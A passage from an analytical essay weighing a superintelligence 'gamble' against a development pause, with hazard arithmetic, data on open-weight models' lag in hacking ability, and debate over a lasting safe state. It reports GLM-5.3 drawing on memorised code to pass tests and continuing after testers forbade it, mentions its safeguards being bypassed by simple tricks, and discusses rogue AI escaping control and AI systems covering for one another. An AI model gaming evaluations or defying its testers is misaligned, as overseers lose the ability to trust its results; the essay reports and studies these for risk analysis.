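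The gamble is still eventually safer than holding if even the lowest possible yearly risk is above zero. But if there is some chance that the risks of all future years add up to almost nothing, holding might always be safer. For a gamble with a 95% risk, a 6% chance of this is enough. For a gamble with a 10% risk, the chance would have to be above 90%.

This all assumes that h is a fixed but unknown number. If the risk instead jumped at random between 1% and 0.01% every year, we would learn nothing about next year's risk from surviving this one, and the average rate would be the correct one to use. Weitzman notes that his result holds for a very long time if rates drift slowly, and weakens after that. The yearly risk probably depends on lasting facts, such as how easy it is to make a dangerous virus, so the fixed case seems closer to the truth. But the risk could also rise as technology spreads,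 and then past survival would be a poor guide to future risk.

### Learning the risk before choosing

People who do not know the yearly risk h can also try to learn it before they decide. Suppose the gamble carries a 30% risk, the horizon is 300 years, and the odds between the two worlds are again even. Gambling gives a 70% chance of survival and holding gives 51%, so anyone who has to choose now should gamble. If they could learn h first, they would gamble in the dangerous world, with a 70% chance of survival, and hold in the safer one, with a 97% chance. Their average chance would then be 83.5%, which is 13.5 percentage points higher than if they gambled without knowing h.

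Research takes time, and people in the dangerous world would face a 1% risk every year until it was finished. If it took twenty years, the overall chance would still be about 77%. Waiting would be worthwhile if the research took less than about 49 years, even if r did not fall in the meantime.

Learning more about the yearly risk, h, is useful only if it could change the decision. Over 300 years, the cumulative risk of holding is about 3% in the safer world and 95% in the dangerous one. Someone who puts the one-time risk, r, at 1% should gamble in both worlds, and someone who puts it at 99% should hold in both. Research on h is therefore most useful to people with middling estimates of r.

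Waiting is a slow way to learn how large the yearly risk is. After fifty years without a catastrophe, the chance that h is 1% has fallen only from 50% to 38%. Counting near misses as evidence can speed this up. Beard and colleagues describe the risk analyst Gordon Woo's argument that records of rare disasters should include those that almost happened, such as asteroids that passed close to the Earth. Suppose there are ten near misses for every catastrophe, whatever the yearly risk. Ten years without a near miss would then lower the chance that h is 1% to 27%, as much as a hundred years without a catastrophe would. In practice, people would first have to agree on what counts as a near miss and how many to expect for each catastrophe.

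## Whether the yearly risk rises as AI gets cheaper and spreads

Many years without a catastrophe are reassuring only if next year's risk resembles last year's. The spread of AI is a reason to doubt that it will, because every year more people can use systems that only a few companies had before. Let g be the yearly growth of h, so that the risk in year t is h × exp(gt). The hazards of all the years up to T then add up to

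cumulative hazard = h × (exp(gT) − 1)/g,

and the chance of surviving to T is exp(−cumulative hazard). As g approaches zero, the formula turns back into hT. The table gives the cumulative risk for a yearly risk that starts at 0.1%.

| Yearly growth g | after 10 years | after 25 years | after 50 years | after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 2% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 8.2% | 27% |
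| 5% | 1.3% | 4.9% | 20% | 95% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 10.6% | 77% | over 99.9% |

The growth rate of the yearly risk, g, hardly affects the total risk over the first decade but accounts for almost all of it by the end of the century, so people would learn very little about g from a decade without a catastrophe.

### How growth moves the break-even horizon

Let T₀ be the break-even horizon at a constant risk, −ln(1 − r)/h. With growth, the horizon becomes

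T = ln(1 + gT₀)/g.

Starting again from 0.1% a year, and assuming that survivors of the gamble are perfectly safe, the horizons in years are as follows.

| One-time risk r | no growth | g = 2% | g = 5% | g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 57 | 37 | 24 |
| 50% | 693 | 135 | 71 | 43 |
| 90% | 2,303 | 193 | 95 | 54 |

For someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's view of the danger and puts the one-time risk r at 95%, the total risk of waiting would reach r after 3,000 years if the yearly risk stayed constant, or after a century if it grew by 5% a year.

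If the yearly risk grows, people also need to know its growth rate more than its starting value. At a constant risk, lowering the yearly figure from 0.1% to 0.01% extends the time it takes to accumulate a 10% risk from 105 years to 1,054. At 5% annual growth, the same reduction in the starting risk extends that time only from 37 years to 80, because it adds about as many years as the risk takes to grow tenfold.

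No risk can grow at such rates forever. At 10% growth, a yearly risk of 0.1% reaches 15% after fifty years. If the same risk instead grows by 5% a year for thirty years and then stays at 0.45%, a gamble with a 10% risk breaks even after 38 years, almost the same as if growth had continued. A gamble with a 50% risk takes about 170 years instead of 71. Whether growth stops therefore matters mostly to people who think the gamble is very dangerous.

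Uncertainty about g lowers the chance of surviving the hold at first but raises it later. If g is equally likely to be 0% or 10%, the chance of surviving fifty years is the average of 95% and 23%, or 59%, compared with 80% if g were known to be 5%. The chance of surviving two hundred years is 41%, nearly all of it from the case without growth, compared with practically zero if g were known to be 5%.

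A growing yearly risk also shortens the best wait before a launch. In Binder's model, if the launch risk is 20% today and falls by a fifth each year, the best wait is 17 years when the yearly risk h stays at 0.1%, and 14 years when h starts at 0.1% and grows by 5% a year. If safety research lowers the launch risk by only 5% a year, the same growth in h cuts the best wait from 46 years to about 24, and people launch at a risk of 6% instead of 1.9%.

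### How a capability spreads

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) sets out a theory of how falling training costs spread AI capabilities. The cost of training a model to a given level falls every year because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. This has an access effect, where more people can afford that level, and a performance effect, where everyone gets more for the same money. Suppose, for illustration, that a system costs $1 billion to train and that the cost falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a company with $37 million can train it, while a company with $1 billion can train a system that would originally have cost $27 billion. After six years, a company with $1.4 million can train the original system. The richest developers therefore stay ahead while developers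 with less money gain the older capability.

A new capability usually appears first at a frontier developer, one of the few companies that train the most powerful models. The developer keeps the model's parameters on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. The capability then becomes cheaper to run, and later some company publishes an open-weight model of similar ability, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Britain's AI Security Institute points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the developer's controls are then permanently lost, because people can remove the safeguards and copy the files. Finally, a model of that ability becomes small enough to run on hardware that nobody monitors.

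Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights. A government that starts a hold next year can stop new models, but the yearly risk will still include the risk from every model already published.

### How far open models are behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models in general ability. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

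Epoch's test is lenient towards open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations Epoch makes to allow for measurement error. If Epoch requires the open model to have the higher score, the delay is six months. The delay may be even longer, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot practise on, and leading companies do not release all their best models.

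AISI tested hacking, a skill closer to the danger. It gave two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran the models on simulated company networks, where an attack has to succeed in many steps. On a 32-step network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had found that open models trailed closed ones by six to ten months.

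No one defended the networks during the attack, so the test shows what a model can do against an unguarded target. AISI also tested few networks and made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

Other testers find that open-weight models trail the frontier by a similar time in hacking. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated a lag of 5.7 months from 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, based on an Epoch index of cyber skills. For the final step, the spread to unmonitored hardware, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

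| What caught up | Delay behind the frontier | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months | AISI |
| Open-weight models, long simulated attacks | nearly 7 months at best | AISI |
| Open-weight models, hacking tasks timed against human experts | 5.7 months | Lyptus Research |
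| GLM-5.3, index of cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Models for a consumer graphics card | up to 12 months | Epoch AI |

It is less clear whether the delay is shrinking. AISI's figures for the delay in cyber fell between 2025 and 2026, and according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the general delay shrank over two years to between four and eight months. Epoch's average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so by Epoch's measure the delay has grown slightly.

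Measuring the delay in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then jointly tested a newer open model, Kimi K3, on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin and could not manage the hardest levels.

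Some of the open models' scores may also overstate their abilities. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), a separate test asked the model to find flaws that researchers had planted in public code, and it drew on memorised code in about 80% of the successful runs examined. It continued to do so after Irregular forbade it. Closed models also recite code, so this affects estimates of what all the models can do more than estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones.

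### How fast the price falls

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated how quickly the price of a given level of AI performance falls. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) needed for a benchmark by the lowest price per token available at the time, then fitted a price trend for a fixed score. On tests of science, mathematics and programming, the price fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

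They attribute about a factor of three a year to better algorithms. To isolate this factor, they divided out the falling price of chips and looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because anyone can host them.

Earlier estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper vary widely. Gundlach and colleagues quote one by Cottier and others of a 10- to 1,000-fold fall a year, and one by Erol and others of 24-fold on one mathematics test and 3-fold on another. They attribute their own lower figure partly to counting the whole cost of running a benchmark. Newer models cost less per token but use many more tokens, so the fall in token price overstates the saving. Their data also start later and may miss an unusually fast early fall.

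The newest abilities get cheap fastest. On the science test, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. But the cost of running whichever model is currently best rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, so the first people to use a new ability pay more than the first users of earlier abilities did.

In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models of late 2025 and early 2026, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far.

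### From the spread of a capability to the yearly risk

All these figures describe how many people could use a capability. The misuse part of h is the product of the number of people able to attempt a catastrophe, the chance that each one tries in a given year, and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The continuous growth rates of these three factors add up to g. If the number of able people grows at 30% a year, the chance that each one tries falls at 5%, and the chance of success falls at 20% as defences improve, then g is 5%. If the chance of success falls at 30% instead, g is −5%, and a risk that starts at 0.1% a year adds up to about 2% over all time.

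Researchers have measured something close to the first of these quantities and very little of the other two. If the chance of success is zero, the number of able people does not matter. A thousandfold increase in the number of people who can break into a web browser would raise the chance of human extinction only if breaking into browsers can lead to extinction, and none of the tests above provides evidence on whether it can.

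Success on a benchmark may not carry over to the physical world. In a laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in 2026, novices used mid-2025 AI models, and the measured benefit was small. This is the right kind of evidence because it tests people using AI rather than the models alone. But the trial used older models, and it provides little evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist, who is far more likely than a novice to produce a dangerous virus.

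Forecasts give a rough idea of g. The median expert's answers to the Forecasting Research Institute about slow AI progress imply a yearly risk of mass deaths from AI of about 0.02% until 2030, 0.05% between 2030 and 2050, and 0.02% afterwards. The experts seem to expect the danger to more than double as AI spreads and then subside. They may be anchoring on round numbers when they answer for 2050 and 2100, so the later fall is weak evidence that the danger will pass.

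### Attack and defence

Whether an attack's chance of success rises or falls depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. Software is the best-documented case so far. Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, which could break into computer systems by itself. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that about five months later, GLM-5.3 had similar abilities and anyone could download it. In their simulations, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with open models, but they also say that GLM-5.3 can help defenders.

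The delay before open models catch up gives defenders a head start, and its value depends on how fast they fix flaws. If they fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, a four-month lead lets them fix 34% of the flaws and a seven-month lead 52%. If they fix 30% a month, the figures are 76% and 92%.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave the model GLM-5.3 fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaw from each fix, then built a web page that could read the files of anyone who opened it. It did this for six recent releases, at about $1,000 each. If prices fell at the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, the same work would cost between $1 and $8 three years later. Mozilla could remove most of this danger by delivering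 fixes sooner, which would cost far less than making Firefox free of flaws.

Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of publishing dangerous capabilities, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot.

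The public evidence of harm is mixed. In early autumn Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked, because GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He expected "an acceleration" in security incidents rather than a sudden jump in risk. A wave of serious flaws in widely used software and a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance followed in late October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it.

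The number of disclosed software flaws is a poor measure of danger, because it rises when defenders search harder, and attackers can no longer use the flaws that defenders fix. Lambert expects the number to rise steeply for a long while and then level off, so the cyber danger would rise and then fall instead of growing steadily. The danger from engineered viruses may follow a different path, because nobody can update eight billion people's immune systems overnight.

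In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues used the term "societal adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm an AI capability does at a given level of spread. People can avoid a dangerous use, defend against it or repair the damage afterwards. A hospital might keep its most important machines off the internet, install software fixes within days and back up its records. Adaptation resembles the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and it matters more as the number of developers grows, because restricting them gets harder. For the yearly risk to stay low, adaptation has to reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds at least as fast as the number of people able to make one rises. Nobody has shown that it can do this for biological weapons.

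### What would still spread during a hold

Researchers measured these delays while the frontier was advancing. If open models stay six months behind, the models an attacker can download improve as fast as the frontier does. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models are 5.7 months behind, so they can handle tasks about half as long.

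A hold that stopped frontier progress would break this pattern. Open models would catch up within about a year, and after that existing abilities would spread to more people but no new ones would appear. The yearly risk might then rise once and level off. If h rose from 0.1% to 0.15% over five years and stayed there, the total risk of holding would match that of a 10% gamble after about 71 years, compared with 37 years under steady 5% growth. Defenders would lose the advantage of having stronger models than their attackers, but they would have unlimited time to prepare for a threat that no longer changed.

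That argument fails if algorithms keep improving. Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, 66 times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that running models becomes three times as efficient every year. If training improved at the same rate, a training run within the limit would match GPT-5's in just under four years. To keep the strongest permitted model no stronger than it was at the start, governments would have to divide the limit by three every year. After a little over four years, the limit would be below the proposed threshold for monitoring.

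The hold would therefore depend on the proposed ban on algorithm research, and checking compliance with that ban is much harder than counting the chips in a building. If the ban held, growth in h would come mainly from dangers that do not depend on AI. If it failed, the chance that somebody secretly built a superintelligence would rise each year as the cost fell. The world would then face the rising risk shown in the first table, with the one-time risk r still to come. A secure state that relied on watching a few large data centres would face the same problem.

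## Whether a lasting safe state exists

Accepting a one-time risk is worthwhile over a long horizon only if the survivors reach a state whose yearly risk, s, is low and stays low. Over T years in that state, the total risk is about s × T, so s must be far below 1/T to keep the total small.

Over a thousand years, 1/T is 0.1% a year. A yearly risk of 0.001% would add up to about 1%, which most people would call safe. Over a million years, a total risk of 1% allows a yearly risk of only one in 100 million. Ord estimates the risk from natural causes alone at one in a million a year, which would add up to 63% over that time. Safety over a million years therefore also requires protection from asteroids and supervolcanoes.

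People who only want to know whether the gamble beats the hold can accept a higher s. The break-even horizon becomes

T = −ln(1 − r)/(h − s).

If the gamble carries a 10% risk and holding carries 0.1% a year, the gamble breaks even after 105 years if s, the yearly risk that remains after it succeeds, is zero. It breaks even after 117 years if s is 0.01%, and 211 years if s is 0.05%. Halving the yearly risk is therefore enough to make the gamble the better choice after about two centuries, but at 0.05% a year humanity would still last only about 2,000 years on average.

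Ruling out a yearly risk of 0.001% with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe, so confidence that a state is safe has to come from understanding what keeps it safe.

### Seven reasons to expect safety

*The discount rate is not zero*, an essay on the EA Forum, argues that the yearly risk will never get close to zero because old dangers linger, people keep inventing new ones, and access to them keeps getting easier. It estimates humanity's expected remaining life at 8,200 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.012% a year. In a September 2022 comment on the essay, the researcher Carl Shulman disagreed. He thinks the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, and gives seven reasons. *Time of perils*, also on the EA Forum, quotes them in full.

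| What Shulman expects | Danger it would reduce |
|---|---|
| Wealth and technology that can withstand any natural disaster | Asteroids, supervolcanoes |
| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere | Natural and engineered diseases |
| Technology that protects neutral countries from a nuclear winter | Nuclear war |
| Cheap local production with short supply chains | Collapse after a disaster |
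| Settlements in space | Disasters confined to one place |
| Aligned AI, which pursues the goals people intend, blocking AI that does not | Hostile AI |
| AI systems that enforce treaties | War with weapons of mass destruction |

These reasons differ greatly in importance. For the next century, Ord estimates a risk of about 10% from misaligned AI and nearly 9% from engineered pandemics, unforeseen technologies and other human-made dangers combined. His figure for natural risk is tiny by comparison. Whether a lasting safe state exists therefore depends almost entirely on disease control, aligned AI and treaties that hold.

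### AI as a defender

A later comment in the same discussion describes how aligned AI might protect people. Today an AI system that escaped human control could copy itself and build robots in enormous numbers, because the available energy and materials are unused. Once aligned systems are using them, a rogue system would have no room to grow. The comment estimates that the solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every person now alive, so a single rogue would be vastly outnumbered and the others would probably detect it.

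Another commenter doubted that aligned AI could fend off rogue systems more than 99.9% of the time, and put the remaining risk at 1% to 5% a century. A reply put it nearer one in a million. Whether 99.9% is high enough depends on the number of attempts. If there were ten serious attacks a year and every success were fatal, defenders who stopped 99.9% of them would leave a yearly risk of 1%. To reduce that to one in a million, they would have to stop 99.99999%. The outnumbering argument is therefore more promising as a reason to expect few attempts than as a reason to expect defenders to stop nearly all of them.

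Having many defenders also helps much less if they share a flaw. Trillions of copies of one model would probably fail in the same way at the same time. According to the EA Forum essay, AI may also be aligned at first and become misaligned later, so people would have to guard against the danger indefinitely, as they do with nuclear weapons.

Researchers can test parts of this route now by planting misaligned systems among trusted ones and measuring how often the trusted ones report them, including when both come from the same model. High detection rates against attackers that adapt would raise confidence in the route, while cases of AI systems covering for one another or helping one another break rules would lower it.

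Defence against disease could work without anyone identifying the pathogen. An epidemic grows only while each infected person infects more than one other on average. If a virus would normally pass from each patient to six people, equipment that blocked 85% of transmissions would cut that to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. This avoids the need to immunise eight billion people overnight, which nobody can do. But people would have to run the equipment nearly everywhere, and a virus that spread silently for months before causing symptoms might still reach the places without it.

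Ordinary colds and flu would be a good test. The route would look much stronger if these infections nearly vanished in towns that installed such equipment, and weaker if people switched it off after a few healthy winters, however well it worked.

### Control by one authority or by treaty

Governments could prevent anyone from building dangerous systems, rather than having to defeat them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers a world in which a single authority, perhaps with AI's help, manages all existential risks. In Shulman's version, separate states would sign treaties renouncing weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that the parties had built or inspected together would enforce the treaties. States already come close to a monopoly on force within their borders. Shulman thinks such an agreement could last for billions of years if every army relied on machines that all parties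 could trust to obey the treaty and refuse to take part in a coup.

Enforcement would also have to keep up with growth. One comment on the essay points out that the risk from ten laboratories working with the deadliest pathogens may be acceptable when the risk from a hundred is not. The number of possible nuclear wars could grow even faster, since two rivals form one pair that could go to war and twenty form 190.

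The main objection to this route is that making an arrangement permanent also makes its mistakes permanent. If the authority or the designers of the AI police had bad aims, nobody could remove them. A permanent tyranny is itself an existential catastrophe, so the chance of one must be included in r. Designers could leave later generations a way to change the rules, but a rival might use it to escape the treaty.

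Confidence in this route would rise if rival governments let one another inspect their AI systems and the inspectors found faults that the other side had planted as a test. Discovering that a large secret project had gone unnoticed for years would lower it. Even good inspections would be weak evidence about the next thousand years, since no treaty has lasted nearly that long.

### Wealth that buys safety

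The third route does not need a superintelligence. Economists have proposed an environmental Kuznets curve, on which pollution rises while a country is poor and falls once it is rich enough to pay for clean air. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that existential risk could follow the same curve.

In their model, technology allows people to consume an amount A. They actually consume a share x of it and give up the rest for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but dangerous process. The yearly risk is

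h = c × A^α × x^β,

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything it allows, the risk doubles. If they keep their consumption at its old level, x halves, which divides the risk by four, so overall it falls by half.

A planner who weighs consumption against survival makes no sacrifices at first, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. The risk therefore rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so at some point the planner starts paying for safety and the risk begins to fall. In the long run it falls each year by

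(β − α)(η − 1)/(β + η − 1) × the growth rate of technology,

where η (eta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. The table gives the result for the simulation's α and β, with technology growing at 2% a year.

| η | Yearly fall in risk | Time for the risk to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1% | about 730 years |
| 1.5 | 0.4% | 173 years |
| 2 | 0.67% | 104 years |
| 3 | 1% | 69 years |

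Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an η of 1.5, in line with economic studies. Humanity has a chance of surviving forever only if η is above 1. At exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, too slowly for the sum of all future risks to be finite. Below 1, the risk levels off above zero.

The simulation starts from a yearly risk of 0.1% today, which rises to roughly 0.16% over about 25 years and then declines. Humanity's chance of surviving for good is about 65%, and this is optimistic because the planner makes no mistakes. Judged only by the chance of survival, a gamble that led to perfect safety would be better than following this curve if r were below 35%. The risk also declines by only 0.4% of its value each year, so it would take well over a thousand years to fall to 0.001%.

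Sacrifices must also reduce the risk more strongly than technology raises it, so β must be larger than α. If the danger also grows with the speed of progress, β must be larger than α + ζ, where ζ is the exponent on speed. With the simulation's α and β, this condition fails if the risk is also proportional to speed (ζ = 1).

Technology must also keep growing fast enough to pay for safety. With the simulation's values, catastrophe is certain if technology grows no faster than the fifth power of time. A hold can still follow the curve if it stops only the most dangerous AI and lets the rest of the economy grow, but not if it freezes technology in general.

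Finally, governments have to act roughly as the planner would. A country that counts only the harm to its own people will spend too little on safety, because most of the benefit goes to others. By a rough calculation with the simulation's formulas, a world of twenty equal countries that all behaved like this would start paying for safety about a century later than the planner, when the yearly risk was above 1%, and humanity's chance of surviving for good would be below 5% instead of 65%.

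The best evidence on this route would be how safety spending changes as countries get richer. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, roughly a millionth of its income. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort, because it leaves out the income people forgo when governments restrict dangerous activities. The curve would be more credible if that wider total grew faster than income for several decades, and less credible if governments kept loosening restrictions to stay ahead of one another.

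### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that nobody has given a good argument for the time of perils hypothesis. In *High risk, low reward*, he says that the safety many writers on existential risk hope for requires a short dangerous period, followed by a very low risk that stays low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century until safety arrives. Humanity's chance of surviving until then is 64% if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 11% if it lasts ten, and about one in 70,000 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this with a 20% daily chance of dying. Someone who faced it for a weekend would have good reason to plan for a long life afterwards, but someone who faced it for a year would not.

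People usually attribute today's high risk to technology, and future technology will be more powerful. Thorstad therefore thinks anyone who gives this explanation should say why the danger will soon shrink, and he examines three answers.

The first reason to expect lasting safety is that humanity will grow wiser. Carl Sagan, who popularized the idea of a time of perils, hoped for this, and Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad finds the idea short on detail. If a country with 5% of the world's population joined a single state that cared about everyone, its concern for human survival would grow at most twentyfold, and he thinks the time of perils hypothesis requires a much larger change. His criticism is fair if unity has to end the danger by itself. But in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a twentyfold increase in concern can raise the chance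 of lasting survival from almost zero to a good one, because growing wealth also reduces the danger.

Settling space is the second answer. Thorstad agrees that it would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these make up a tiny part of the total risk. He doubts that a few colonists on Mars would defeat a superintelligence able to control the whole Earth. Settlements around other stars might get years of warning, but people will not build them for many millennia.

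Thorstad calls the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. He criticises an early version in which consumption caused the danger, because engineered diseases and AI come from new technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their current model, which makes technology the source of risk, answers this criticism. His other criticisms still apply. Safety research can itself be dangerous, because a country that could deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. Governments also tend to neglect safety when other countries share the benefit and elections are close. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that bad policy could reduce or even reverse their result.

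In 2022 Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false", while the later article concludes only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. In both he argues about the value of reducing existential risk, not about whether to gamble on AI. The article explicitly sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, because that raises too many questions for one paper. Its objections therefore apply more to holding than to gambling. If wisdom, wealth and space settlement will not lower the yearly risk, people will face it for as long as they hold. That helps the case for the gamble, provided AI can bring lasting safety.

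### Whether a small chance is enough

Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state if it survives, and that the argument against a long future needs more than 99% confidence that humanity will never reach one. Another commenter objected to his use of Weitzman's reasoning about uncertain rates. The objection draws on the economist Christian Gollier's finding that the effective discount rate rises over time, instead of falling, when investments are compared by their future value instead of their present value. This puzzle does not affect estimates of survival, because probabilities of survival can be averaged.

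The same reply can be made for the gamble. Suppose a 10% gamble has only a 1% chance of leading its survivors to perfect safety, and otherwise leaves them with the same 0.1% yearly risk. Beyond about 2,500 years, it still gives a better chance of survival than a hold whose yearly risk stays at 0.1%. But if the hold also has a 1% chance of reaching perfect safety on the same date as the gamble, the gamble is worse over any period. So a small probability of lasting safety favours the gamble only if launching a superintelligence makes that safety more likely than waiting does.

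Thorstad accepts that even a one-in-a-million chance of a short dangerous period followed by permanent safety can make the future enormously valuable. He answers that a low probability still reduces that value in proportion, and that other doubts, such as whether the future will be good, reduce it further. He also says the exact belief matters, because people might find it plausible that the risk will fall ten-thousandfold within 200 years but much less plausible that it will never flare up again.

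Brief returns to a higher yearly risk would greatly increase the cumulative risk. Suppose the yearly risk falls from 0.1% to 0.00001%. If it stayed there, the cumulative risk over ten thousand years would be 0.1%. If it returned to 0.1% for one decade in every five centuries, the cumulative risk would be about 18%.

Thorstad's last point is that it would be unusual for a risk that has recently risen and is still growing to soon fall almost to zero and stay there forever. Without a specific argument for this, he would not expect people to give it even a one-in-a-million chance. Critics replied that a sudden rise after a long safe past is surprising too, and everyone who thinks the risk is high now already accepts that. They added that many dangers pass, as an infection does for a patient who recovers. One in a million is too confident an estimate, since we can't tell from such general considerations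 whether a new danger will last. But Thorstad is right that people who hope for permanent safety need to identify a mechanism that would produce it.

### One transition or many

The simple gamble has one dangerous moment, but the first superintelligence may design a more capable successor, and people or machines would then have to check again whether the new system pursues the intended goals. If each generation carries its own one-time risk r, five steps at 10% each leave a 59% chance of survival, and the break-even horizon against a hold at 0.1% a year rises from 105 years to 527.

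| Risk of each step | Survival after 1 step | after 5 steps | after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 90% | 79% | 69% |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 90% | 82% | 81% |

In the bottom row, humanity could take any number of steps and still have an 81% chance of surviving them all. In the middle row, the risk falls with every step, but the sum of the risks still grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain if the steps never stop.

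There are good reasons to expect later steps to be safer. An aligned system could check its successor far more thoroughly than people could, and it would already have the resources to contain a failure. But a method that keeps one generation aligned may not work on a more capable one, and a hidden flaw in the first system could pass to all its successors. The bottom row would be more plausible if the methods developers use to align one of today's models worked on the next with little change, and each model had fewer new kinds of failure than the last. The top row would be more plausible if every generation brought failures that the old tests missed.

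Repeated steps also make a one-time risk resemble a yearly one. A new generation every five years, each with a 10% risk, amounts to a yearly risk of about 2.1%, far worse than the hold it was supposed to replace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that in Charles Jones's Russian-roulette model of technology, the best plan is to advance to a certain level and then stop for good, if extra consumption loses value quickly enough. For AI, that would mean taking the gamble once or twice and then holding. Preventing the next step would then require the same means of detecting and stopping secret projects that a hold requires today, though a superintelligence might help.

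## What follows if the gamble is survived but fails

The break-even formula allows only extinction or perfect safety, but a launch can also go badly in at least two ways that don't kill everyone. People may survive but still face a yearly risk f, which is a partial exit. Alternatively, a person or an AI may take control of the world, run it badly and never lose power. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill all humans, and the survivors might live under its control indefinitely.

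### The arithmetic of a partial exit

Let q again be the chance that people who survive the launch reach the secure state, where the yearly risk is s. The chance of surviving to year T is

(1 − r) × (q × exp(−sT) + (1 − q) × exp(−fT)).

In the running example, the gamble carries a 10% one-time risk, holding carries a 0.1% yearly risk, and the secure state is perfectly safe. If surviving the gamble always leads to safety, the gamble matches holding's survival probability after about 105 years. If it leads to safety only half the time and otherwise returns the world to a 0.1% yearly risk, the break-even point is about 201 years. If the yearly risk after a failed gamble is 0.3% instead, the break-even point is about 674 years.

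The yearly risk after a failed exit could be lower than under the hold if AI helped doctors stop engineered viruses. It could be higher if several rival governments ended up with superintelligences and used them to design weapons, especially since the launch would have ended whatever agreement kept the risk low. The table gives the break-even horizon in years.

| Chance that survivors reach safety (q) | f = 0.05% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.3% | f = 1% |
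|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 105 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 90% | 111 | 116 | 140 | 195 |
| 50% | 140 | 201 | 674 | 798 |
| 25% | 168 | 368 | 1,454 | 1,492 |
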